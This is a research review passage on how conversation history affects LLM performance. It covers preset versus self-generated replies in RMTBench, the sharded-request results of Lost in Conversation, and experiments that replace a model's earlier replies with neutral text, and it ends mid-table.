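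To check the judge, Xiang and colleagues had three people compare pairs of replies from 500 dialogues. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with the majority vote 78% of the time overall and 72% on plot advancement, where it did worst. The individual annotators agreed with the majority 83%, 84% and 77% of the time, but these figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

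A Qwen judge might favor Qwen models, but the evidence is mixed. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers, and Qwen2.5 judges supported Qwen2.5 answers 7.6 percentage points more than the other judges did. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were.

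Such a preference would distort RMTBench's rankings more than it would distort the preset gains. A fixed bonus for Qwen cancels out of the gain when the same judge scores the same model in both versions. But the bonus might not be fixed. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer text they find predictable, and reading ChatGPT-4o's replies could make a Qwen model write less like Qwen. That would make Qwen's gains look too small, and they are already the largest in English.

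A more serious problem with the self-generated scores is that the user is scripted. A model that asks many questions builds up a history of unanswered ones, which would not happen with a person. This mismatch may cause some of the decline over long dialogues.

The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and many effects found in models of that period have since faded, so experiments on newer models are needed to show whether it still matters which model wrote the history.

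### Later tests of borrowed histories

Several later papers tested the effect of another model's replies. The most systematic is by Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had nine models each write the early turns of a conversation, then had every model write the final turn after every history, including its own. With history author A and final model B, the effect of the switch is

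Δ(A→B) = score of B after A's replies − score of B after its own replies

One of their tasks asks ten questions about a text and scores only the last answer, by its word overlap with the correct one. Qwen2.5-72B, which had the big English gain in RMTBench, scored 0.2 to 3.2 points higher after the replies of each of the other eight models than after its own. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.5 to 4.5 points lower after the replies of each of the other eight. Preset replies can therefore raise or lower a score.

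The other task adds formatting and wording rules over three turns. Here the switches changed success rates by about −8 to +13 percentage points. The largest gain was GPT-5-nano's, after replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this gain may not reflect a better final turn, because the score depends partly on how well the early turns followed the rules, and another model wrote those turns in the switched conversations.

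Khraishi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the results:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε

Here μ is the average effect, α(A) is how much A's replies help or hurt other models, β(B) is how B responds to other models' replies in general, and ε is what remains. The formula accounts for roughly 70% of the variation between pairs. RMTBench tested five models as B but only one, ChatGPT-4o, as A. Its gain of four points may be specific to ChatGPT-4o's replies, and replies from a weaker model could have produced a smaller gain or a loss.

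Zhu and colleagues directly varied the quality of the earlier replies in role-play. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's messages and the plot, and rewrote the character's lines in two versions, a good one that was specific and natural and a poor one that was generic and repetitive. Four models then wrote replies at different points in the conversations. On a five-point scale, their replies averaged 4.64 after the good versions and 4.30 after the poor ones. The gap was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and only 0.10 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks, but they were just 0.01 apart after the poor versions.

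The paper also reports that good histories raised scores by 0.21 and poor ones lowered them by 0.13 relative to the original conversations. These figures are harder to interpret because the baseline was a single shared set of replies, and the four models never continued the original histories.

Unlike RMTBench's judge, the one used by Zhu and colleagues could see the history, so they checked whether it was scoring the history instead of the reply. They kept the replies fixed and swapped the histories shown to the judge. The same reply scored on average 0.16 lower next to a good history than next to a poor one, probably because it looked worse by comparison. Showing the judge the history therefore hid part of the effect, and the replies written after good histories were in fact better. This experiment supports the idea that the quality of the history affects the quality of a model's replies,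 and it uses newer models than RMTBench. It does not measure the gap between preset and self-generated history, since no model continued its own replies.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) did make that comparison, with nine models that played one side of radio exchanges. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the correct ones increased the share of words that their new replies had in common with the reference answers, for all nine models and every prompt. However, a judge's scores for overall quality fell slightly. The models seem to have copied the vocabulary of the correct replies without becoming better at the task.

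The same study also found that mistakes reinforced themselves, but only with an overly detailed prompt. Once a model had answered with a bare acknowledgment, it became more likely to do so again, and putting the correct replies into its history stopped this. With less detailed prompts, a history of the model's own replies and a history of correct replies gave indistinguishable results on another measure of overlap with the reference.

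A history containing another model's replies can even decide whether a model passes or fails. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations in which a simulated user's demands gradually become unreasonable. In one, a beginner's spreadsheet grows into a business system that the user wants within a couple of months, and the model has to object. Part of the study used cases that one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model received the passing model's whole conversation and wrote only the final reply, it passed 62.5% of the time. In the reverse direction, 60.4% of passes became failures. No verdict changed when a model received its own earlier conversation again.

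These reversals cannot be attributed entirely to the assistant's replies, because the borrowed conversation also included the simulated user's reactions to the first model. When Chen, Li and colleagues transferred only the user's messages and let the second model write all the replies, 45.8% of failures still became passes and 54.2% of passes became failures. RMTBench avoids this problem by using the same scripted user messages in both versions.

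On average, preset histories did not inflate the scores in *TurnFlow*. Models passed 32.5% of 200 cases when they wrote only the final reply after a preset history, and 36.5% when they held the whole conversation, a difference of eight cases.

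## Lost in Conversation: the same request given at once or piece by piece

Laban and colleagues changed when the user's information arrives, whereas RMTBench keeps the user's messages fixed and changes who wrote the replies. They gave 15 models the same tasks as one complete request and as a series of partial messages, and the models scored 39% lower on average with the partial messages. The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) praise its experimental design in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*. The award committee discussed the age of the tested models but judged that the conclusions still apply to current ones.

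The 39% combines the effects of receiving the information late, the model's own earlier replies and a longer input. Other conditions in the same study help separate these effects.

### From one request to several messages

The requests come from existing benchmarks. One is a school maths problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a snowball fight while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long Jay needs to get 60. Eight snowballs melt per hour, so the pile grows by 20 − 8 = 12 per hour, and Jay needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

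Laban and colleagues split each request into "shards", short messages that each add one piece of information. The snowball problem has five shards. In the first, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the fight. The other four add, in order, that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs per hour, that he needs 60, and how fast they melt. After four shards, the sensible answer is 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The fifth makes that answer wrong, and a model that has already given it must revise it.

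A language model drafted the shards by splitting and rewording each request. The first shard always states the overall goal, and the others must make sense in any order. Laban and colleagues then ran three versions of each request ten times each, using the original wording, the shards joined into one message, and the joined shards in shuffled order. They dropped any request for which either joined version scored less than 80% of the original's score. Two of them reviewed the rest by hand, which left 600 requests.

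### Five versions of the same request

FULL gives the model the original request in one message. CONCAT lists the shards as bullet points in one message, with an instruction to take all of them into account. In SHARDED, the user reveals at most one shard per message, and the model replies each time.

The other two conditions add reminders to the conversation. In SNOWBALL, every message repeats all the earlier shards and adds a new one. RECAP is a SHARDED conversation with an extra final turn in which the user lists all the shards again. According to the final version of the paper by Laban and colleagues, the user also tells the model in this turn that its earlier answers were wrong.

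Because CONCAT contains no assistant replies, the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED reveals nothing about the effect of packing a dialogue into one prompt.

SHARDED uses native format, and the history contains the tested model's own replies. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and slightly rewords each shard when revealing it. Other GPT-4o-mini calls decide whether each reply contains an answer and extract it for scoring. The conversation ends at the first correct answer or when the shards run out. The tested model gets no warning that the first request is incomplete, but adding one raised scores by only about 1%.

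### A drop of 39%, 35% or 25 points

The main experiment ran each request ten times per model in each of the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED settings, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There are six tasks. In Code the model writes a Python function, in Database a database query, and in Actions a set of function calls based on BFCL. Math uses school problems like the one about snowballs. These four tasks have right and wrong answers. The other two, writing a caption for a table and summarizing about 20 documents, allow partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages below are calculated from the published scores of individual models. The summary task did not fit into the context of two models, so they are missing from that row.

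| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Drop from FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 30% |
| Database | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 | 59% |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 44% |
| Math | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 31% |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 32% |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 36% |

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, which Laban and colleagues take as evidence that cutting and rewording the requests lost little information. The filter partly guarantees this result, because it removed the requests whose scores fell most after rewording. This is the right choice for a control, but it means the 95.1% does not show how well models handle rewording in general. Even after filtering, about 30% of the total drop in Code appears with CONCAT, which involves no multi-turn conversation.

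The paper gives three different figures for the drop from FULL to SHARDED. The 39% is an average of relative drops. For each model and task, divide the SHARDED score by the FULL score, then average over tasks and models:

drop = 1 − average(SHARDED / FULL) = 1 − 0.61 = 39%

The first figure in the 2025 preprint by Laban and colleagues gives a drop of 35%, which the final version changes to 39%. The 35 was probably in percentage points, because the average on the four tasks with right and wrong answers falls about 35 points, from 84.2 to 49.4.

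The introduction to both versions describes a 25-point drop, from 90% to 65%, but the published scores support the 39% figure instead. A fall from 90 to 65 is a relative drop of only 28%, and neither number matches the averages in the results table. Across all six tasks, the models average 66.5 with FULL and 39.6 with SHARDED, a difference of 27 points. The 25 points may be a loose rounding of that difference, but the starting and final scores are too high.

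### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each request ran ten times per condition, Laban and colleagues could also measure how much the result varied. If S₁ to S₁₀ are the scores of the ten runs, then

P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10

A = 90th percentile of the ten scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

P is the average performance. A, the "aptitude", is the model's performance in its good runs, and U, the "unreliability", is the gap in performance between its good and bad runs. Each is calculated per request and then averaged over all requests.

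Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten runs with FULL. Its scores are P = 100, A = 100 and U = 0. With SHARDED it solves the problem in six runs and fails in four, so P falls to 60. The 90th percentile is still 100, so A stays at 100, but the 10th percentile falls to 0, so U rises to 100. All of the loss counts as unreliability. If the model instead failed in all ten SHARDED runs, A and U would both be 0, and the loss would count as a loss of aptitude.

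From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The models' published aptitude scores average 76.2 in FULL and 64.5 in SHARDED, and their unreliability scores average 23.5 in FULL and 49.9 in SHARDED. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep their ability in a conversation but become much less dependable.

The metrics exaggerate this contrast on tasks with right and wrong answers. With ten runs, any request that the model solves between two and eight times gets A = 100 and U = 100. A model that goes from solving nearly everything to solving each request 60% of the time will show almost no loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability, whatever the cause. Llama-3.1-8B was already inconsistent with FULL, and its unreliability rose only from 49 to 56, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13 to 50. The distinction between aptitude and unreliability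 still matters to users, because a model that sometimes succeeds is worth trying again in a new conversation.

Some of the extra variation also comes from the simulated user, whose wording and choice of shards differ between runs, while the user's message in FULL is always the same. Laban and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. With GPT-4o-mini as the tested model at temperature 0, unreliability in SHARDED was 51 with the simulated user at temperature 1 and 30.5 with the user also at 0. For GPT-4o, the same change made little difference (31.8 and 29.7).

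Even with both temperatures at 0, unreliability stayed at about 30 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.8 and 6.8 respectively in FULL. Language models are not perfectly deterministic at temperature 0, and small early differences can grow, as in the tool-calling tests.

### What the gaps between conditions isolate

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues ran all five conditions on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

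| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

For GPT-4o, the 2.1-point gap between FULL and CONCAT is a fairly clean measure of the effect of the new wording and bullet points, since both give the same information in a single message.

The 31.8-point gap between CONCAT and SHARDED combines the effects of timing, length and the model's own replies. The simulated user in SHARDED also rewords the shards again.

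RECAP and SNOWBALL narrow this down because their last message contains every shard, as CONCAT does. If the earlier conversation had no effect, the model should solve the task from that last message as often as it does with CONCAT. It may also have succeeded at an earlier turn. Let c be the chance of success with CONCAT and s the chance that the conversation succeeds before the last message. The total chance of success would then be

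s + (1 − s)c

which is never lower than c. GPT-4o should therefore have scored at least 90.9 in both conditions. It fell short by 14.3 points in RECAP and 25.6 in SNOWBALL, so something in the earlier conversation must have interfered with its use of a complete request. GPT-4o-mini fell short by 17.9 and 22.6 points.

This makes it unlikely that the models fail only because they overlook a fact from an earlier message, since the last message repeats every fact. But the earlier conversation contains both the model's replies and the user's partial requests, and either could cause the failures. Length alone is a less likely cause, as most of these tasks need fewer than 8,000 tokens in total. The gap between RECAP and SNOWBALL is harder to explain, because in RECAP the model gets one more attempt and is also told that it was wrong, and both could help.

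Repetition helps less in practice than the RECAP score suggests, because a real system does not know which message will be the user's last. SNOWBALL could work in a real chat, and Laban and colleagues estimate that it recovers 15 to 20% of the loss between FULL and SHARDED. The scores above give a recovery of 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini.

Spreading a request over several turns does not always lower scores, as a translation test shows. The user revealed a German document two sentences at a time, and the model had to translate everything it had received so far. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with FULL, 38.5 with CONCAT and 40.9 with SHARDED, and GPT-4o-mini stayed between 41.7 and 43.4. The SHARDED conversations again contained the model's own replies, but new sentences hardly affected the translation of earlier ones. In the snowball problem, by contrast, one new fact changes the whole answer.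 The drop on other tasks seems to depend on having to revise earlier answers rather than on having several turns as such.

For 31 of the longer requests, Laban and colleagues made versions with two to eight shards. Both models were already much less reliable with two shards, and the researchers conclude that the exact number makes no major difference. However, GPT-4o's results suggest that it makes some difference. Its unreliability was 19 with a single message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight.

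### How realistic the simulated conversation is

Three GPT-4o-mini components run each conversation, and all of them can make mistakes. Laban and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the simulated user revealed exactly one shard in 96% of its messages. Some slips did not matter and the user sometimes corrected others later, so they judged about 98% of the conversations valid overall. At these error rates, simulator errors could account for only a small part of the drop.

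The scoring helps the models in SHARDED. In a conversation with five shards, the model gets up to five attempts, and the best one counts. If it guesses the right answer early, it gets full credit and the conversation stops before it can change that answer. In FULL and CONCAT, the model gets only one attempt. The actual performance drop from receiving information in pieces could therefore be larger than the measured 39% on these tasks.

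Laban and colleagues also expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because real users don't always behave as the simulated user does. The simulated user states the goal in the first message, never gives up or misunderstands a term, and always supplies everything the model needs by the end.

Other features of the test make it harder than a real chat. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user is too passive and doesn't correct wrong assumptions. If the model answers "3 hours" to the snowball problem, the simulated user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. A real person would be more likely to point out that the answer ignores the melting. Laban and colleagues rarely saw the simulated user make such corrections.

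People also tend to give more than one fact at a time. In an experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, annotators reproduced complete requests through a chat interface and revealed everything in 34% of cases. Incomplete requests are therefore common, but a user who reveals one fact per message is an extreme case. This objection applies less to the test with two shards, where the models already struggled.

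These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their relative size. The claim that 39% is a conservative estimate is therefore plausible for these tasks and this scoring, but unproven for conversations with real people. The final version of the paper is more careful on this point than the headline figure suggests, calling the experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test".

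### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues blame the models' tendency to answer too early. In Code and Math, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Later attempts also grew longer, and final answers in SHARDED were 20 to 300% longer than those in FULL and CONCAT, as though the models kept adding to an old answer instead of starting again.

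The link between timing and success is a correlation. A model may answer early because a problem looks simpler than it is, and it might have failed on that problem anyway. The pattern also has exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when its first attempt came 60–80% of the way through the conversation, but only 50.2 when it came in the final 20%.

Training experiments give stronger support. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to wait until it has enough information, then answer as it would have answered a single complete request. The results followed the same trend in five models, and the paper concludes that the loss from incomplete requests is "largely closeable". The method trains both the waiting and the final answer, so the gain does not show how much waiting alone contributes. But it does suggest that models can learn to avoid much of the loss without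 becoming larger.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call intent mismatch. They argue that an early answer is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, because training rewards models for being helpful. The trouble is that the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want, and then reads the next message as support for its guess. They split the chance of a response R in a conversation C into two parts:

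P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The sum runs over the user's possible intentions I. P(I | C) represents how well the model infers what the user wants, and P(R | I) represents how well it does the task given that intention. On this account, conversations make only the inference worse.

To test the idea, Liu, Zhu and colleagues put a second model, the "mediator", between the user and the tested model. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, following rules drawn from earlier failures. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the four tasks from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9 for FULL. Giving the model a memory system that stores facts about the user raised the average only to 56.5. They conclude that the model must understand how the facts fit together as well as remember them.

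Besides clarifying the request, the mediator removes the tested model's own wrong answers from its input, because it replaces the whole conversation with a single rewritten message. The improvement could come from a clearer statement of the user's intent, from the removal of those answers, or from both.

Two of their broader arguments are weaker. They write that training and scale alone cannot close the gap because the conversation lacks necessary information. But by the end of a SHARDED conversation the model has every shard, and those shards are enough for it to do well with CONCAT. *Found in Conversation* also closed much of the gap through training. As further evidence, they cite a constant drop of about 60% across the original 15 models. The column they appear to rely on lists the share of performance that models kept, so the average drop is 39%, ranging from 34% to just under 50%.

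*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), by a team from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft that includes Laban, returns to the effect of the model's earlier replies. The team uses "context pollution" to describe how a wrong interpretation stays in the model's own messages and influences later ones. On the full set of 107 database requests, gpt-5.4-mini scored 56.1% in the normal conversation, 63.6% when the request was combined into one message, and 69.2% when the researchers removed its earlier replies from the conversation.

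That last figure is surprisingly low, since the 15 older models averaged 80.9 with CONCAT on the same task. The simulated user may have lowered it by distorting some of the shards. If the team built the combined request from the simulated user's messages rather than the original shards, that request would contain the same distortions, and the simulator would account for more of the loss on this task than the original checks suggested.

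Pollution and intent mismatch are compatible explanations. In the snowball example, the model misunderstands the user's problem by assuming that no snowballs melt, and its answer of "3 hours" then keeps that assumption in the conversation. The two accounts differ mainly on the remedy. If the old answer lowers performance, removing it should help even when nobody restates the request.

### Newer models and other tasks

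Researchers have repeated the comparison on newer models, with varying results. In the table, the single-message condition is FULL unless listed as CONCAT, and all drops are relative.

| Study and task | Model | Single message | In pieces | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, four tasks | average of 15 models | 84.2 | 49.4 | 41% |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues, four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 38% |
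| Liu, Zhu and colleagues, four tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 36% |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues, four tasks | GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 47% |
| *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, Database | gpt-5.4-mini | 63.6 (CONCAT) | 56.1 | 12% |

The FULL average for GPT-5.2 is recalculated from its four task scores, because the paper prints 92.7, which does not match them.

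Liu, Zhu and colleagues used the original shards but revealed them in a logical order. They describe the original test as shuffling the shards at random, although Laban and colleagues write that the simulated user chose whichever shard fitted best. The order made little difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 when it received the shards in logical order and 50.4 in the original experiment, and its FULL scores were almost identical in the two experiments.

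Laban's own team also reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a February 2026 news report in The Decoder, puts the new drop at 33%, and at only 10 to 20% for some models on Python tasks. According to the report, the new comparison used CONCAT as the single message, while the original 39% used FULL. The older models did slightly worse with CONCAT than with FULL, so the improvement is probably a little smaller than six points.

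Newer models have improved most clearly at programming, though not all of them have. In SHARDED conversations on Code, gpt-5.4-mini solved 83% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking 78.4%, compared with an average of 50.6% for the original 15 models. GPT-5.2 solved only 39.4% in the test by Liu, Zhu and colleagues. The teams may have allowed the models different amounts of reasoning, which could explain part of the difference. But reasoning does not prevent large drops on every task, as DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking still fell from 92.2 to 42.3 on Actions.

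The drop is smaller for questions with short factual answers. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that require combining several facts into pieces, and tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct ones. Without access to documents, the models' average score fell from 0.230 on whole questions to 0.190 on split ones, a drop of 17%.

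They then added retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents at each turn and passes them to the model. The drop was 11.7% when the program searched with all the user's messages so far and 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase Laban and colleagues found.

Retrieval adds another way to fail, because the user's wording determines which documents the model sees. Handa and Azad used CONCAT to separate failures caused by rewording the request from failures caused by the conversation itself. If the score falls between FULL and CONCAT, the rewording has harmed the search, and the system is "lost in translation". If it falls only between CONCAT and SHARDED, the conversation is the problem. Some systems mostly had the first problem, while others found the right documents over several turns but the model failed to combine them.

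In *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that listen and speak, the measured effect of splitting a request can depend on which single-message version it is compared with. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with FULL, 81.6% with CONCAT and 76.6% with SHARDED. It therefore did 6.6 points better with the request in pieces than with the original request, but 5.0 points worse than with the same shards in one message. All four commercial models in the test scored lower with SHARDED than with CONCAT, by 5.0 to 25.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Native Audio Dialog scored 55.0% with SHARDED, lower than both its 85.0% with FULL and its 80.0% with CONCAT.

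## Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text

In the tests by Laban and colleagues, models did worse in a conversation even when the last message repeated every fact. Either the model's own replies or the user's partial requests could have caused this. To measure how much the replies contribute, Li, Fu and colleagues (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2027) replaced the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. Scores rose by 0.027 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, about a seventh of what the models had lost by receiving the request in pieces. The average is small partly because large losses on some tasks and models offset large gains on others.

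### How the replay works

The study tests GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on 627 requests from the six Lost in Conversation tasks. Each model receives every request both whole (FULL) and in pieces (SHARDED), and answers at temperature 0.

The replay starts from a finished SHARDED conversation. Li and colleagues keep the user's messages as they were and replace each of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged". The same model then writes a new last reply, which they score in the same way as the old one. If N stands for the neutral word and T for the number of turns, the two replies are

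original: M(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u_T)

replay: M(u₁, N, u₂, N, …, u_T)

In the snowball problem, the model may have answered "3 hours" after the fourth message, before the user mentioned that the snowballs melt. The replay keeps the five user messages in the same order but replaces the model's reply to each of the first four with neutral text. If the model now gets the right answer, 5 hours, its earlier replies may have caused its original mistake.

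This is a preset history with almost empty replies. Unlike a combined request, it keeps the turns separate and doesn't change when the user gives each piece of information. But it changes both the length of the history and the content of the replies, so the study also needed a length control.

### How much of the loss comes back

Scores fell from FULL to SHARDED by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The average drop was 0.186, or about 19 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 27 points for the 15 older models in the original study. Grok had the best score on complete requests (FULL), but Luna's score fell less.

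Neutral replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 over 2,973 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041 for the gain. The gain is small in large part because DeepSeek's score fell by 0.149. The other four models gained about 0.07 on average, roughly 40% of their loss. Li and colleagues do not explain why DeepSeek differed.

Results vary just as much by task. In Actions, all five models lost a lot in SHARDED and all five gained from neutral replies, by 0.223 on average. Losses were also large in Database, but neutral replies recovered only 0.036, and some models did worse with them. By contrast, in the earlier result, gpt-5.4-mini gained 13 points on the same kind of request when researchers removed its replies altogether.

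In Code, the loss from FULL to SHARDED varied more between models. Neutral replies lowered the score by 0.133, and four of the five models did worse with them. A likely reason is that earlier replies contain drafts of the program, which the model can extend when a new requirement arrives. Without those drafts, it has to start again from instructions scattered across the conversation.

The other three tasks gained only about 0.01 on average. The loss from FULL to SHARDED varied widely between models in Math, was moderate and fairly even across models in table captions, and was smallest in summaries. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a separate run of the benchmark, Qwen3-14B lost 24 points in Math, an average of 39 in Code, Actions and Database, and an average of 14 in the two writing tasks.

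Across the 30 combinations of model and task, those with larger losses tended to gain more from neutral replies (a rank correlation of 0.553). Part of this correlation is built into the calculation:

loss = FULL − SHARDED

gain = neutral − SHARDED

The loss and the gain both subtract the same SHARDED score. If a model happens to do badly in SHARDED on one task, both look larger, even if its earlier replies didn't cause the low score.

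On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the replay turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose from 69% to 75%. Some of these reversals would have happened in any rerun, even at temperature 0.

The scoring may also understate the gain. If Li and colleagues kept the original rule that a conversation ends at the first correct answer, some of the recorded successes were lucky attempts, and the replay allowed only one attempt to repeat each of them.

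### Shorter history or different content

Replacing a 40-word reply with one word removes its content and also shortens the history. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues made a second version in which they repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. A 40-word reply became "Acknowledged" 40 times. If the effects simply add up, then

effect of short replacement = effect of content + effect of length

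effect of matched replacement = effect of content

and the difference between the two is the effect of length. If models had improved only because they had less to read, the matched version would show no gain.

On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the matched one by 0.068. Every conversation was tested with both replacements, so differences between conversations cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that the gain on these conversations came mainly from removing the content of the replies.

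The two numbers give only a rough comparison. The confidence interval for their difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so it does not exclude a length effect as large as the overall gain of 0.027. Li and colleagues also matched word counts, not token counts, and when they checked Qwen3-14B's prompts, the token counts often differed substantially. A word repeated 40 times is also strange text, which could have its own effects.

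The gain of 0.069 is more than twice the overall gain of 0.027. Li and colleagues chose ten conversations for each model and task before seeing any length-matched results, then kept those with valid scores and at least one earlier reply to replace. Conversations without such a reply can't benefit from the replay, so leaving them out raises the average, but this explains very little of the difference. Only 36 of the 300 chosen conversations dropped out for any reason. If all 36 had nothing to replace, as did the same share of the full set, removing them would raise the overall gain from 0.027 to only about 0.031.

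Chance is a better explanation. With so few conversations, the confidence interval for the 0.069 gain runs from 0.024 to 0.115, which includes the overall figure. The larger number is therefore no reason to think the true average gain is closer to 0.07.

### Replacing one reply at a time

Replacing every reply does not show which ones caused the trouble, so Li and colleagues ran a second experiment called "Turn Surgery". They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model rewrite all the later replies to the same user messages. They repeated this for each earlier reply.

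They used conversations that had gone badly. On tasks with right and wrong answers, a conversation qualified if the model had succeeded with FULL but failed with SHARDED. On the two writing tasks, it qualified if the model's score had dropped by at least 0.10. Of the 977 qualifying conversations, they used up to eight for each model and task, 237 in all.

In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the score. On average, 57.6% of a conversation's edits made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. When any edit helped, usually more than one did, so a single bad reply was not always responsible.

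The 63.7% is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues selected conversations that had failed. Failure is partly bad luck, so these conversations would tend to do better when run again even without edits, an effect called regression to the mean. The selection also means that edits can't lower scores on tasks with right and wrong answers, because every score starts at 0. All of the harmful edits must therefore come from the two writing tasks.

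Several attempts per conversation make a lucky success more likely. There were about six edits per conversation. If a rerun succeeds by chance with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 10% and k = 6, this is 47%. In the experiment, at least one edit turned failure into success in 76 (48%) of the 157 conversations with right and wrong answers. Luck at this rate could produce a similar figure even if the edits had no benefit.

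To separate the benefit of editing from the effect of a second try, Li and colleagues took 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations and ran each edit alongside an unedited version, which kept the original reply but again had the model rewrite everything after it. The edited version scored higher in 57 of 219 pairs, the same in 127 and lower in 35. Its average advantage was 0.085, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154, so editing itself helped, at least for this model. Over all 237 conversations, the gain over the original recording was 0.148, but a good part of that may have been luck.

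The unedited version does not remove every effect of selecting failed conversations. These probably contain worse replies than successful ones, and replacing a bad reply helps more than replacing a good one. The 0.085 therefore applies only to failed conversations.

Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 compared with an unedited rerun of the last reply, about four times the gain from a single edit. One reason may be that a single edit leaves other replies in place and lets the model write new ones, so the same mistake can remain or return. For example, if the edit removes the model's "3 hours" after the fourth snowball message, but the model had already guessed "3 hours" after the third, the wrong answer is still in the conversation. The two comparisons also use different baselines, because the model can rewrite several replies in the unedited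 rerun for a single edit but only the last reply in the unedited rerun for the full replacement.

The position of a reply barely predicts whether replacing it will help. Replacing replies near the start helped slightly more often than replacing later ones, and the distance to the final message made almost no difference. A program designed to remove only harmful replies would need another way to find them. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (*Where Did We Go Wrong?*, 2026) estimate which of a model's earlier interpretations ruled out what the user wanted, then remove or check the most suspicious ones. Their system needed 46 to 79% fewer additional turns to recover from failures than the best alternative they tested.

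The effects of the edits were not perfectly repeatable. For each of 60 conversations, Li and colleagues ran the edit with the largest effect two more times. In 43 conversations, the direction of the effect (helped, hurt or no change) was the same in all three runs. In the other 17, it changed at least once, even though the temperature was 0.

### Neutral replies are not always neutral

Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" removes its guesses from the history, but also gives it several very short answers to imitate. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem in a test with videos. The user asks, for instance, which object in a video they are thinking of, and gives clues such as "It collides with something blue". As in the text tests, the clues arrive either all at once or one per message.

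In the table, the "own replies" column gives results for the normal conversation. For the next three columns, Suresh and colleagues altered the same recorded conversations by replacing each earlier reply with "Noted.", deleting the earlier replies, or putting the conversation into a single turn as a text transcript. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five tasks with 3,218 questions in total.

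| Model | Own replies | "Noted." | Replies deleted | Packed transcript | All clues at once (CONCAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
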